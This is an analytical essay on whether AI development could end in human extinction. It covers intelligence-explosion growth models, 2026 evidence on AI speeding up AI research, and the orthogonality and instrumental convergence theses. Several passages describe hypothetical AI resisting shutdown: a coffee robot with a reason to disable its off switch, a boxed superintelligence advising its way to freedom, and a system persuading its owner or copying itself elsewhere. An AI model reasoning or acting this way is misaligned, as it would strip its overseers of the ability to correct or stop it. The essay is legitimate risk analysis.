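# Whether AI development could end in human extinction, given the problems the world already has

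## The singularity and the argument that it threatens human survival

The technological singularity, or "the singularity", is a hypothetical point at which AI-driven technological change becomes too fast for people to predict or direct. Accounts of how it might happen involve artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people, and superintelligence, which is AI that far surpasses the best humans in practically every field. The usual explanation of how AGI might quickly lead to superintelligence is an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI and each gain speeds the next.

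Some writers argue that an intelligence explosion could kill everyone. Others reply that this risk is exaggerated, or that humanity needs superintelligence to deal with nuclear weapons, epidemics and mass poverty. Both views predate the technology. The statistician I. J. Good, who first described the intelligence explosion, thought humanity needed it to survive, but some thirty years later he suspected it would lead to extinction.

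El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025) complain in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* that writers use AGI, superintelligence and Good's term, "ultraintelligence", interchangeably. The difference matters because AGI would roughly match people, while superintelligence might be as far above people as people are above frogs or fieldmice, a comparison Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) make in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*.

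### Good, Vinge, Kurzweil and Joy

In 1951 Alan Turing, the British pioneer of computing, predicted that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and said that people should at some stage expect them to take control (quoted in Muehlhauser, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, 2012). I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing breaking German codes in the Second World War, described how this could happen in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that could outdo the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called the first such machine the last invention that people need ever make, and thought it would probably arrive before 2000.

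In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, the filmmaker James Barrat points out that people who quote this passage usually leave out the proviso that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". They also usually leave out the paper's opening sentence, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." Barrat thinks Good, who was writing during the Cold War, had the arms race, pollution and war in mind. In a biographical note that he submitted for an award in 1998, Good wrote that he now suspected "survival" should be "extinction", because he thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

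Vernor Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science fiction writer, gave the word "singularity" its current meaning in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. John von Neumann had used it in the 1950s, apparently for accelerating progress in general. Vinge described "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He argued that people solve problems thousands of times faster than natural selection because they can test solutions in their heads, while natural selection tests them by letting animals live or die. Minds faster than ours would open a similar gap between themselves and us. He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030, and he listed human extinction as a possible result. He did not think governments could hold the process back, because a law against such machines "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

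The American inventor Ray Kurzweil gave the hopeful version in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Its opening chapter, *The Six Epochs*, describes a period of change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. Kurzweil expects people to merge with their machines, live as long as they want, and overcome disease, pollution and poverty. He put the singularity in 2045 and repeated that date in 2024. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky observed in 2007 that Kurzweil's approach is hard to reconcile with Vinge's idea, because Kurzweil extends today's growth curves past the point where Vinge says prediction stops working.

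Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, was alarmed by a conversation with Kurzweil in 1998. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) grouped robotics with genetic engineering and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) because the products of all three could copy themselves and multiply, unlike a bomb, which goes off once. These technologies would also require knowledge more than rare materials, which would put them within reach of small groups. Joy proposed "relinquishment", a deliberate refusal to pursue certain kinds of knowledge, and cited as a precedent the American decision to give up biological weapons unilaterally. Kurzweil (2000) answered that development was inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and oversight instead. In his book, he added that a ban would lead people to do the work in secret, and responsible scientists could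 not easily get the tools for defence. Kurzweil conceded that genetic technology already posed an existential threat, but he and Joy disagreed about whether anyone could stop development.

### How capable AI is now

As of December 2026, AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they write most of the code at leading AI companies. They can also do original research in mathematics and computer science. In early November 2026 a system running an Anthropic model proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in the theory of quantum computing. Human experts have since worked through the proof and understood it, as Scott Aaronson (November 2026) reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!*. AI systems are less reliable on ordinary paid work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects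 at least as well as a human professional. Anthropic (November 2026), in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, reported a score of 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2, whereas the best agent scored 2.5 per cent when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. Whether this amounts to AGI depends on how strictly one reads "nearly all intellectual work". Rendall and colleagues note that many people now expect AGI within a decade and that a few think it has already come. Some industry leaders go further: Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that "we are now in the singularity", and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark told the International Monetary Fund in October that it had begun that year. They use the word more loosely than Vinge, for whom superhuman intelligence was the essence of the singularity. Fable 5.2 does not yet surpass the best humans in practically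 every field, since it falls short of a professional on more than half of the index's freelance projects.

### What counts as an existential catastrophe

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) sorted risks by scope, from one person to all of humanity, and by intensity, from recoverable harm to harm that destroys or permanently cripples its victims. He defines an existential risk as one that is global in scope and terminal in intensity, where the bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

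Extinction means the death of every human being. Bostrom gives the example of a superintelligence that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. Existential catastrophe is a wider category that includes extinction and any permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects that leaves people alive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes permanent disempowerment, in which people live on, perhaps in material comfort, but have no meaningful influence over where civilization goes and no realistic way to regain it. A global catastrophe does great harm worldwide, but humanity could still recover. Bostrom includes a world war with conventional weapons in this category, and adds that calling such an event endurable does not make it acceptable.

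A future in which machines killed everyone and then flourished might not meet the first half of his definition, because a superintelligence built on Earth would itself be Earth-originating intelligent life. That would reassure few people who worry about extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki avoid the problem by defining extinction as the disappearance of *Homo sapiens*, regardless of what remains.

These distinctions also determine how much a pessimist has to prove. Evidence that AI could crash financial markets or start a regional war is not evidence that it could kill everyone. Human populations live far apart and in very different circumstances, and some could adapt even after an unprecedented disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore hold that anyone who argues that extinction is likely has to explain why intervention, survival, adaptation and recovery would each fail. Bostrom, however, argues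 that waiting for conclusive evidence of an existential risk is a poor policy, because nobody gets to learn from the first mistake. The two points are compatible, since the first concerns what it takes to show that extinction is likely and the second concerns what it takes to justify precautions.

### The argument in four premises

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith summarizes the core worry in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He writes that sufficiently advanced AI agents would hold great power, and that any with flawed goals could by default have reason to take control from people. His full argument has more steps, which *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates as a chain from highly capable systems, through misaligned goals and the pursuit of power, to permanent human disempowerment. A shorter version that also considers the state of the world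 is as follows.

1. AI may improve beyond human ability quickly.
2. Such AI may not do what people want.
3. It would have the means to kill everyone or to disempower them permanently.
4. The world as it is will not prevent this.

Therefore, pursuing the singularity raises the risk of human extinction.

Premise 1 is a more cautious form of Good's intelligence explosion. Rendall and colleagues think its early stages are arguably visible already, because AI coding agents now do so much of the engineering of new AI. Growth models differ on whether this loop would accelerate or fizzle out. Carlsmith does not regard a sudden takeoff as essential, and he seems right, since a slow rise could also end with machines far more capable than people. Speed matters mainly for premise 4, because it determines how long governments and engineers have to notice a problem and respond.

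Premise 2 is about misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users want. A system can be misaligned without being conscious or hostile, as with Bostrom's calculating device, which kills without malice. The premise is worded as a possibility ("may"), but Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that it is close to certain.

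Some pessimists argue from misalignment, and others from the gap in intelligence between AI and humans. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks opinions about AI risk into chains of reasoning, contains 14 chains, from 12 speakers, in which an AI pursues goals that leave no place for humans. Six more, from four speakers, start from the intelligence gap and conclude that people could not control or negotiate with something so much more capable. Reasoning from the gap alone is weaker because it shows only that people would be at the mercy of such a system, whose actions would still depend on its goals.

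In support of premise 3, Vinge offered a thought experiment against the idea of keeping a superintelligence in a box. If you were under house arrest and your jailers thought a million times more slowly than you, then over years of your own time you would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set you free. This argument appeals to intuition, and escaping falls far short of killing eight billion people. The premise also doesn't establish extinction. An AI that permanently took power but left everyone alive would satisfy the premise and would be an existential catastrophe, but humanity would not be extinct. Anyone arguing for extinction therefore has to defend the claim that the AI would kill everyone, as well as the claim that it would take over.

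Premise 4, unlike the others, is about people. The premise is that regulators, engineers and company owners will fail to avoid loss of control, a state in which people can no longer correct or shut down the AI systems that matter. Almost nobody wants this, and all three groups have strong reasons to avoid it.

Because each step on this route presupposes the ones before it, its probability is a product:

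P(catastrophe) = P(1) × P(2, given 1) × P(3, given 1 and 2) × P(4, given 1, 2 and 3)

Someone who gives every factor an even chance gets a result of one in sixteen, or about 6 per cent. Factors of 80 per cent give 41 per cent, and factors of 10 per cent give one in ten thousand. These illustrative figures show how people who differ moderately on each premise can differ enormously on the conclusion. The calculation also covers only one route. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against combining every danger in one equation, because deliberate misuse, careless organizations and gradual dependence on AI have different causes and could do harm even if premise 2 were false.

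### Where the world's existing problems come in

Present global problems bear on this argument in four ways, and people who bring them up do not always mean the same one.

Some of these problems are risk factors, conditions that make other catastrophes more likely without being one of them. Great-power war is the obvious example. Rendall and colleagues describe how automating warfare could shorten the time for decisions in a crisis, and how a weaker nuclear state that was losing ground might be tempted to hand launch decisions to AI. Such conditions support premises 3 and 4, since a world at war has more dangerous machinery connected to AI and less capacity to supervise it.

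Rivalry, which led Good to change his mind, also gives governments and companies a reason to hurry. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that the American government set up a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Rendall and colleagues do not think China is yet determined to race to superintelligence, so the United States could provoke the race it fears losing. A race speeds up the improvement in premise 1 and discourages the precautions that might falsify premise 4.

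Disease, poverty and pollution are also given as reasons to want superintelligence, by Good in 1965 and by Kurzweil today. Even Rendall and colleagues, who oppose a race, accept that AGI might reduce conflict over scarce resources and help to monitor arms control agreements. These benefits could make the conclusion's claim that superintelligence "raises" the risk of extinction wrong, even if all four premises are true. Building superintelligence brings a transition risk, the one-off danger when people first build and use it. Without superintelligence, people still face a background risk, the danger from all other causes, which builds up each year. If superintelligence would remove most of that background risk, the total risk of extinction might be lower with it than without it.

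Present problems also compete with extinction risk for attention and money. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Müller, 2020) gives the singularity one heading in a list that includes privacy, manipulation, opacity and bias, which are all issues with systems already in use. A reader could accept the whole argument and still think that these issues deserve effort first. That choice of priorities has no bearing on whether premises 1 to 3 are true, but it does affect premise 4, because whether the world prevents a catastrophe depends partly on how many people are working on it.

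## Whether AI progress could run away from human direction

Good's reasoning that a better designer should produce a better design supports premise 1, that AI may improve beyond human ability quickly. But the improvement could be tiny or take decades, and the next one could be smaller still. Whether AI could improve too fast for people to direct it depends on how large these improvements are and how long each one takes.

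### Chalmers's version of Good's argument

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restated Good's argument in steps that can each be challenged. He calls a system as intelligent as people "AI" and one more intelligent than the most intelligent person "AI+". "AI++" surpasses that person by at least as much as that person surpasses a mouse. He argues that there will be AI before long, that AI+ will follow soon after AI, and that AI++ will follow soon after AI+. Each step holds only "absent defeaters", such as a disaster or a decision not to build such systems. He allows plenty of time, with "before long" meaning within centuries and "soon after" meaning within decades.

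He gives two reasons for expecting AI at all. The brain is a machine, which engineers could in principle emulate, and evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should manage it too. Getting from AI to AI+ requires a method that people can extend. Having children, for example, reliably produces human-level intelligence but doesn't give anyone a way to go beyond it, whereas programmers can usually improve a program.

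Chalmers's argument depends most on the step to AI++, where he assumes that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation of machines is 10 per cent better than the last, the fiftieth is more than a hundred times better than the first. But if the gains halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5, the total improvement levels off at about 21 per cent. Both patterns fit Good's remark that a better machine could design a still better one.

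### A simple growth model

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, reduce this question to one number, r. They consider a case where AI has taken over AI research and the supply of computer chips stays fixed, so all progress comes from better software. Software that is twice as good lets the same chips do twice as much research. The number r is how many times software doubles in quality for each doubling of all the research effort to date.

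Take r = 1.5. One doubling of software then requires total effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/1.5), or about 1.59, so each doubling takes 59 per cent more research than the one before. But the software is now doing the research, and it works twice as fast as it did one doubling ago. Dividing 1.59 by 2 gives 0.79, so each doubling takes 79 per cent of the time of the last. In general:

length of a doubling ÷ length of the previous doubling = 2^((1−r)/r)

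If the first doubling takes 12 months, the second takes nine and a half and the tenth takes six weeks. Infinitely many doublings would fit into about 58 months, at which point the formula gives software of infinite quality. No real quantity becomes infinite, so the model must fail before then, but it could describe several years of very fast change first.

With r = 0.7, each doubling requires 2.69 times as much research as the last. Researchers work only twice as fast after each doubling, so the next one takes about 35 per cent longer, and the tenth takes more than 14 years. Progress continues, but the feedback loop is too weak to keep it from slowing.

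These two cases look fairly similar at the start. Three doublings take 29 months in the first and 50 in the second, and anyone measuring progress with noisy benchmarks might need a year or two to tell which case they were in.

Nobody knows r precisely. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, use a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a central value of 1.2. Spreading probability evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale gives about a 58 per cent chance that r is above 1. The consequences vary greatly with r, as the following figures show for a first doubling that takes one year.

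| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.83 times | 17,900 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 53 years |
| 1.0 | the same | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 6.3 years |
| 1.5 | 0.79 times | 4.4 years |
| 3.6 | 0.61 times | 2.5 years |

Davidson and Houlden also allow for a ceiling on how good software can become, and for the waste that grows as more researchers work in parallel. Either could end an explosion that had already begun. Analysts estimate r from the history of human research by comparing the growth of effort in a field with the growth in the efficiency of its algorithms. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the data as weak and the models as misspecified. It finds the evidence for r above 1 suggestive but highly uncertain,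 and recommends targeted experiments. That seems fair. The model helps show what the disagreement is about but is much less useful for forecasting a date.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that growth assumptions of this kind lack support. He disputes the hypothesis that self-improving agents will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He thinks such an ambitious claim needs strong evidence, and that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom provides it.

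One of Thorstad's objections is that good ideas become harder to find. Doubling the density of computer chips now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The growth model already allows for this. When r is 1.5, research gets harder with every doubling, but progress still accelerates because the workforce improves faster than the problems get harder. The chip example also counts against the objection, because density doubled some twenty times over about four decades while research effort doubled just over four times, which corresponds to an r of about 5. There was no explosion in chip progress because chips were not doing the research. Thorstad lists diminishing returns as one of several reasons to ask for stronger evidence, and does not treat them as decisive.

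His point about bottlenecks is harder to answer. Even if AI speeds up nine-tenths of a research project without limit, the whole project can go at most ten times faster, because the remaining tenth takes as long as before. In AI research the most likely bottleneck is computing power, because researchers have to test their ideas by training models. Suppose, as Cotra (2026) does in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, that labour and computing for experiments matter about equally. Doubling the labour while the chips stay fixed then raises research output by only 41 per cent. With r at 1.5, each doubling of software would take about 12 per cent longer than the last instead of 21 per cent less, and r would have to exceed 2 for progress to accelerate. Defenders of the explosion can reply that better software also lets the same chips run more experiments, which loosens the constraint.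 How much it does so is an empirical question that matters as much as r.

Thorstad also doubts that past progress shows the kind of growth a runaway would require. Bostrom treats the speed of improvement as the effort applied divided by "recalcitrance", a system's resistance to improvement, and he suggests that recalcitrance could fall as systems become more powerful. He bases this on a historical doubling time of about 18 months for hardware and software. Thorstad answers that fifty years of exponentially better hardware brought ever smaller gains in intelligence, which suggests that recalcitrance has been rising. Much depends on how intelligence is measured. A chess program that goes from losing every game to beating the world champion has made a decisive gain from its opponents' point of view, however many doublings of hardware it needed.

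### Evidence from the AI companies in 2026

When Thorstad wrote, almost nobody had data on AI systems doing AI research. Three companies now provide some, and their results conflict.

The most dramatic figures concern Anthropic. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and the commentaries on it, Anthropic is improving its models at about twice its earlier pace, and METR tentatively attributes some 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, another name for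 AI improving AI.)

A doubled pace of progress means that AI has sped up researchers' work by much more than a factor of two. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, notes that progress comes partly from larger training runs, so software progress has to be perhaps two to three times faster to double the total. If labour is only half of what produces better software, labour has to rise by the square of that, or four to nine times. Because the easy ideas are found first, she raises the estimate to roughly tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold. If the effect compounds, Cotra writes, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now all expect AI that could replace a company's entire human research staff to arrive in 2027, largely because of METR's findings. Less than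 three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up this large by November at under 4 per cent.

There are good reasons to hesitate before following them. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when one includes other companies' models. The estimate also rests largely on tasks with clear answers.

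The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, argues instead that Anthropic's jump in late 2025 may be a one-time step that OpenAI took a year earlier. OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models that reason at length before answering, and then stayed roughly linear. Coding agents were too weak at the time to have caused that speedup. This explanation fits the public data well. If it is right, Anthropic's pace should now level off, whereas a feedback loop would increase it further. METR's attribution of the jump to AI rests on redacted material, so outsiders can't yet choose between the two explanations with much confidence.

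Google's data suggest a slower pace. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also found that AI is automating some components while humans remain involved.

Then on 29 November the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, notes that Kavukcuoglu did not go as far as saying the loop runs on its own. His remark seems to contradict the October finding, and may partly do so, since a chief executive promoting new models has reason to make the process sound impressive. But both could be true. Three more Gemini 4 models followed Argon in the five weeks after its release. Ideas may also be getting harder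 to find, and AI's help may be what keeps progress at its old rate, which would make AI a major factor without any acceleration. The October finding deserves more weight because it comes from a formal assessment, while the November remark has no published measurement behind it.

OpenAI's results fall somewhere in between. The company announced in September, in *Research acceleration* (2026), that it had built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, and was aiming for an automated researcher by March 2028. People still set its research priorities and decide which results to pursue. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), by October OpenAI's agents were completing, without human help, 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March.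 They succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites the OpenAI and Google data as evidence against the forecasters. Benchmark trends imply that by September the best AI could do tasks of nearly 27 hours with 80 per cent reliability. He calculates that this is 133 times the figure from OpenAI's own records, which would be about 12 minutes. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because it compares the best available models with those in use at OpenAI, but the ratio is still 33 when he matches the models. Reliability matters a great deal for a feedback loop, since somebody has to notice the failures of an agent that fails half the time. Anthropic could be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, but outsiders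 can't check without comparable data from Anthropic.

### What the results in mathematics add

AI's success in mathematics is the best evidence that it can have original ideas. The system that proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture could not have copied the proof, because the problem was open.

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Patel (2026) expects what happened in math to happen in AI research. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. He now thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years at most, and that superintelligence will likely arrive by 2030.

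AI research is partly like mathematics. Some of its tasks, such as making a program run faster or a model predict text more accurately, have a clear score, and AI can try thousands of solutions. But a computer can check a proof in minutes, while a new training method may take weeks and many chips to test, and there is no score for deciding what is worth testing. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) sums up the early results of a test of that question as "No". Still, AI's results in mathematics undermine the argument that AI can only rearrange what people already know and would therefore stall when it had to make discoveries.

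### People and organizations as the brake

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI will transform society and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they expect society to change more slowly, because the pace depends more on how fast people and organizations adapt than on how fast AI improves. In medicine, they argue, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years, so a superintelligence would not cure nearly every disease overnight. They want institutions to find faster ways of testing drugs safely, and object both to people who ignore such bottlenecks and to people who want to preserve them.

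Narayanan and Kapoor, two of the three, had defended a related position in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which compared AI with electricity and the internet. The newer essay takes the idea of AI improving AI more seriously. Kapoor and colleagues want to measure it, and they think most existing tests use the wrong tasks, ones where success is easy to verify. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on such tasks and on open-ended work. When they had AI agents do open-ended AI research and write papers about it, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers.

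Their finding about open-ended research counts directly against a rapid explosion, at least with present systems. The argument about slow institutions is less relevant to premise 1. A company can use a better model in its own research the day it finishes training, without persuading a regulator or retraining customers, so the delays that slow AI's adoption in hospitals hardly affect the feedback loop. Slow institutions also mainly delay activities that need people's cooperation, such as introducing a new drug, which requires approval. A system that had got out of its makers' control wouldn't seek approval. Kapoor and colleagues partly answer this by calling for resilience, which would make society harder to damage whatever any particular AI does. That is a reason to doubt premises 3 and 4, but it is compatible with very fast progress inside a laboratory.

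### How fast is fast enough

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, points out that predictions about superintelligence combine a view of where AI is heading with a view of how fast it will get there. Premise 1 does the same. The later premises need AI to go "beyond human ability", because people can probably stop a system they can outthink, but they depend less on this happening "quickly".

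Even in the slow case, with r at 0.7, software improves eightfold in a little over four years on a fixed stock of chips, and in practice companies would keep adding chips. The model measures efficiency, so we can't tell from it whether that would be enough for AI to pass the best humans in every field. But it gives no reason to expect progress to stop at the human level.

An explosion would mainly take away the time to correct mistakes. Suppose a company needs three months to test a new system for dangerous goals or abilities. With r at 1.5, a test that began at the start of the tenth doubling would finish after the eleventh, and its results would describe a system already two generations old. With r at 0.7, the company would have more than 14 years before the tenth doubling was complete. The twofold speed-up that METR reports is much closer to this second, more manageable case. Three months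 of testing would then overlap with what used to be six months of progress, which is uncomfortable, but a company could still wait for the results if competition allowed it.

Premise 1 is only that AI "may" improve quickly, so a fast but not explosive rise is enough to satisfy it. The evidence supports this premise, since plausible values of r lie on both sides of 1 and one leading company may already have doubled its pace with AI's help, but it doesn't justify expecting an explosion. People who expect the slower rise can still believe that AI threatens human survival, but they have to explain why governments and companies would fail to act despite years of warning.

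## Whether superhuman AI would act against people

Fast progress would make AI powerful, but how it used that power would depend on its goals. Premise 2 is that AI beyond human ability may not do what people want. The philosophical case for it rests on two theses that Bostrom set out in 2012. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?* (Vold and Harris, 2021) defines the orthogonality thesis as the claim that a system's intelligence is logically independent of its goals. It defines the instrumental convergence thesis as the claim that almost any intelligent system is likely to arrive at certain subgoals, such as acquiring resources, whatever its final goals are.

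### Why intelligence does not guarantee good goals

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at finding the means to an end, and this skill does not determine the end. A chess program looks for moves that lead to positions with a high score. If a programmer puts a minus sign in front of the score, the same program will look just as skilfully for ways to lose. A superintelligence would presumably understand human wishes very well, but it might not share them, just as a con artist understands his victims' wishes without sharing them.

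In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini discuss an objection by Müller and Cannon, who accept that orthogonality may hold for skill at finding means. But they argue that a machine could threaten humanity only if it had a richer kind of intelligence, which includes reflecting on its own goals. Such a machine would seek rational and ethical coherence, and so might not keep the goal it started with. Bales and colleagues reply that people in the past have threatened large parts of humanity without examining their goals in this way. Müller and Cannon's requirement also seems too strong. Designing weapons, making money and deceiving officials all take skill at finding means, and a machine that did these things better than anyone would be a threat even if it never thought about its goals.

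The orthogonality thesis shows only what is possible. Vold and Harris set out the whole argument in numbered premises, and its conclusion is that it is possible to build AI that threatens humanity's existence. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel points out that human intentions, training material and technical limits will constrain an AI's goals, so the risk depends on which goals future systems actually get. The thesis is a good answer to anyone who thinks a superintelligence would be too wise to harm us, but not to someone who thinks engineers will manage to give it decent goals.

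### Why many goals give reasons to resist shutdown

An agent with more money, knowledge and influence can usually get more of what it wants. Bales and colleagues imagine an AI whose only goal is to prove theorems. It would still have a reason to get money, because it could use the money to hire research assistants or pay for computers. Avoiding shutdown is useful in the same way. In a public exchange in 2019 with Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, the computer scientist Stuart Russell described a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. The robot can't fetch coffee if it is switched off, so it has a reason to prevent that even though it doesn't fear death or want power for its own sake.

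How strong that reason is depends on the circumstances. Suppose that finishing the task is worth V to the robot, that there is a probability p that someone will switch it off first, and that disabling the switch would cost it c in time and effort. The robot gains by disabling the switch when

p × V > c

If a robot values fetching a cup of coffee at 1 and has a 2 per cent chance of being shut down first, it gains 0.02 by disabling its off switch. It will leave the switch alone if the drawbacks of disabling it outweigh that gain. An open-ended goal, such as making as much money as possible, has a higher value than a single errand, so it gives the system a stronger reason to resist shutdown. A more capable system also has a stronger reason to resist, because it can outwit people more easily.

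In 2008, Steve Omohundro described these "basic drives" as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", but some may be weak or absent even if nothing counteracts them. The legal scholar Peter Salib argues that an AI might avoid improving itself because it might be unable to control the goals of its improved successor. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow concludes that some of the subgoals are plausibly convergent and others are not. However, he assumes that an AI's desires are a random sample of all possible desires, and developers are very unlikely to build an AI that way.

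The thesis also assumes that AI will have goals. Carlsmith expects this because systems that plan towards goals are useful for complicated tasks, and because training might produce such planning even if nobody intended it. Eric Drexler, an engineer who has written about AI safety, answers that people can and should build advanced AI without goals of this kind. Companies have mostly done the opposite and now sell agents that work on long tasks. But AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* describes "goal-directed" as a vague term, and the kind customers pay for may be very different from a zealous drive to control everything. A coding agent that treats its job as finished once the program runs has a small V and little reason to fight a shutdown.

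The pseudonymous writer Arepo (2026), in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, suspects that instrumental convergence is too vague to have made any predictions, and thinks that on its best interpretation it predicts AI behaviour badly. This is partly right. The inequality above is precise, but nobody can measure V or c for a language model, so a believer can explain both a model that resists shutdown and one that doesn't. Instrumental convergence is still a good reason to check whether models behave this way, but we can't reliably use it to estimate how often they will.

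### Pinker and LeCun on the will to dominate

ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?* quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who thinks that people who fear an AI takeover wrongly assume that intelligence implies a will to power. He says the two traits merely happened to come together in *Homo sapiens*. He also thinks that a machine so intent on making paperclips that it turned people into them would be "artificially stupid", and that no technologically sophisticated society would invent such a machine and give it power.

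LeCun takes a similar view. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that humans try to dominate one another because evolution favoured those who did. AI has not had to compete for survival, so they saw no reason for it to have the same drive.

Pinker and LeCun are probably right that intelligence does not bring a lust for power, but the coffee robot has a reason to disable its off switch even without one. Commenters on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* made this point in reply to Pinker's remark about an "alpha-male lust for domination", and were surprised that he did not seem to know of instrumental convergence. The paperclip machine also need not be stupid in any way that would make it less dangerous, since by Bostrom's definition it would be stupid only if it were bad at making paperclips.

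Pinker's claim that nobody would build such a machine is harder to dismiss. LeCun defended a version of it against Russell, arguing that designers would put safeguards into a machine's objective and add more as they discovered new kinds of bad behaviour, much as laws and education shape what people do. For the coffee robot, they could add a penalty, d, for disabling the switch, and the robot would leave the switch alone as long as c + d was greater than p × V. This works for misbehaviour the designers have thought of. But a cleverer robot might persuade its owner not to press the switch, or copy itself to another computer, and the designers would have to notice these possibilities before they could penalize them.

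LeCun's answer also works only if engineers can write a machine's objective. His paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposes a machine with some of its basic objectives hard-wired. But he has said that ordinary large language models cannot be controlled this way. His answer therefore applies to machines he would like people to build, and offers limited reassurance about those that companies are building now.

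Pinker took up the subject again in autumn 2026 in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026), after Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, challenged him to a public debate. He declined, calling such debates a spectator sport, and repeated that most of the doom scenarios, including the paperclip machine, are "preposterous". He also argued that pessimists treat intelligence as a quantity that can keep growing until it reaches omniscience. In his view, an intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

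Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replied that his argument needs only the common-sense claim that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, and that some later model will be more intelligent than people. He cited studies that found a general factor of ability in rats and primates, and noted that the AIs best at translation are also best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics. He also brought up a debate from 2022, when language models could not work out how many trophies are on a table after someone puts down two and then one more. Pinker guessed that larger models would not overcome such failures, but GPT-4 did.

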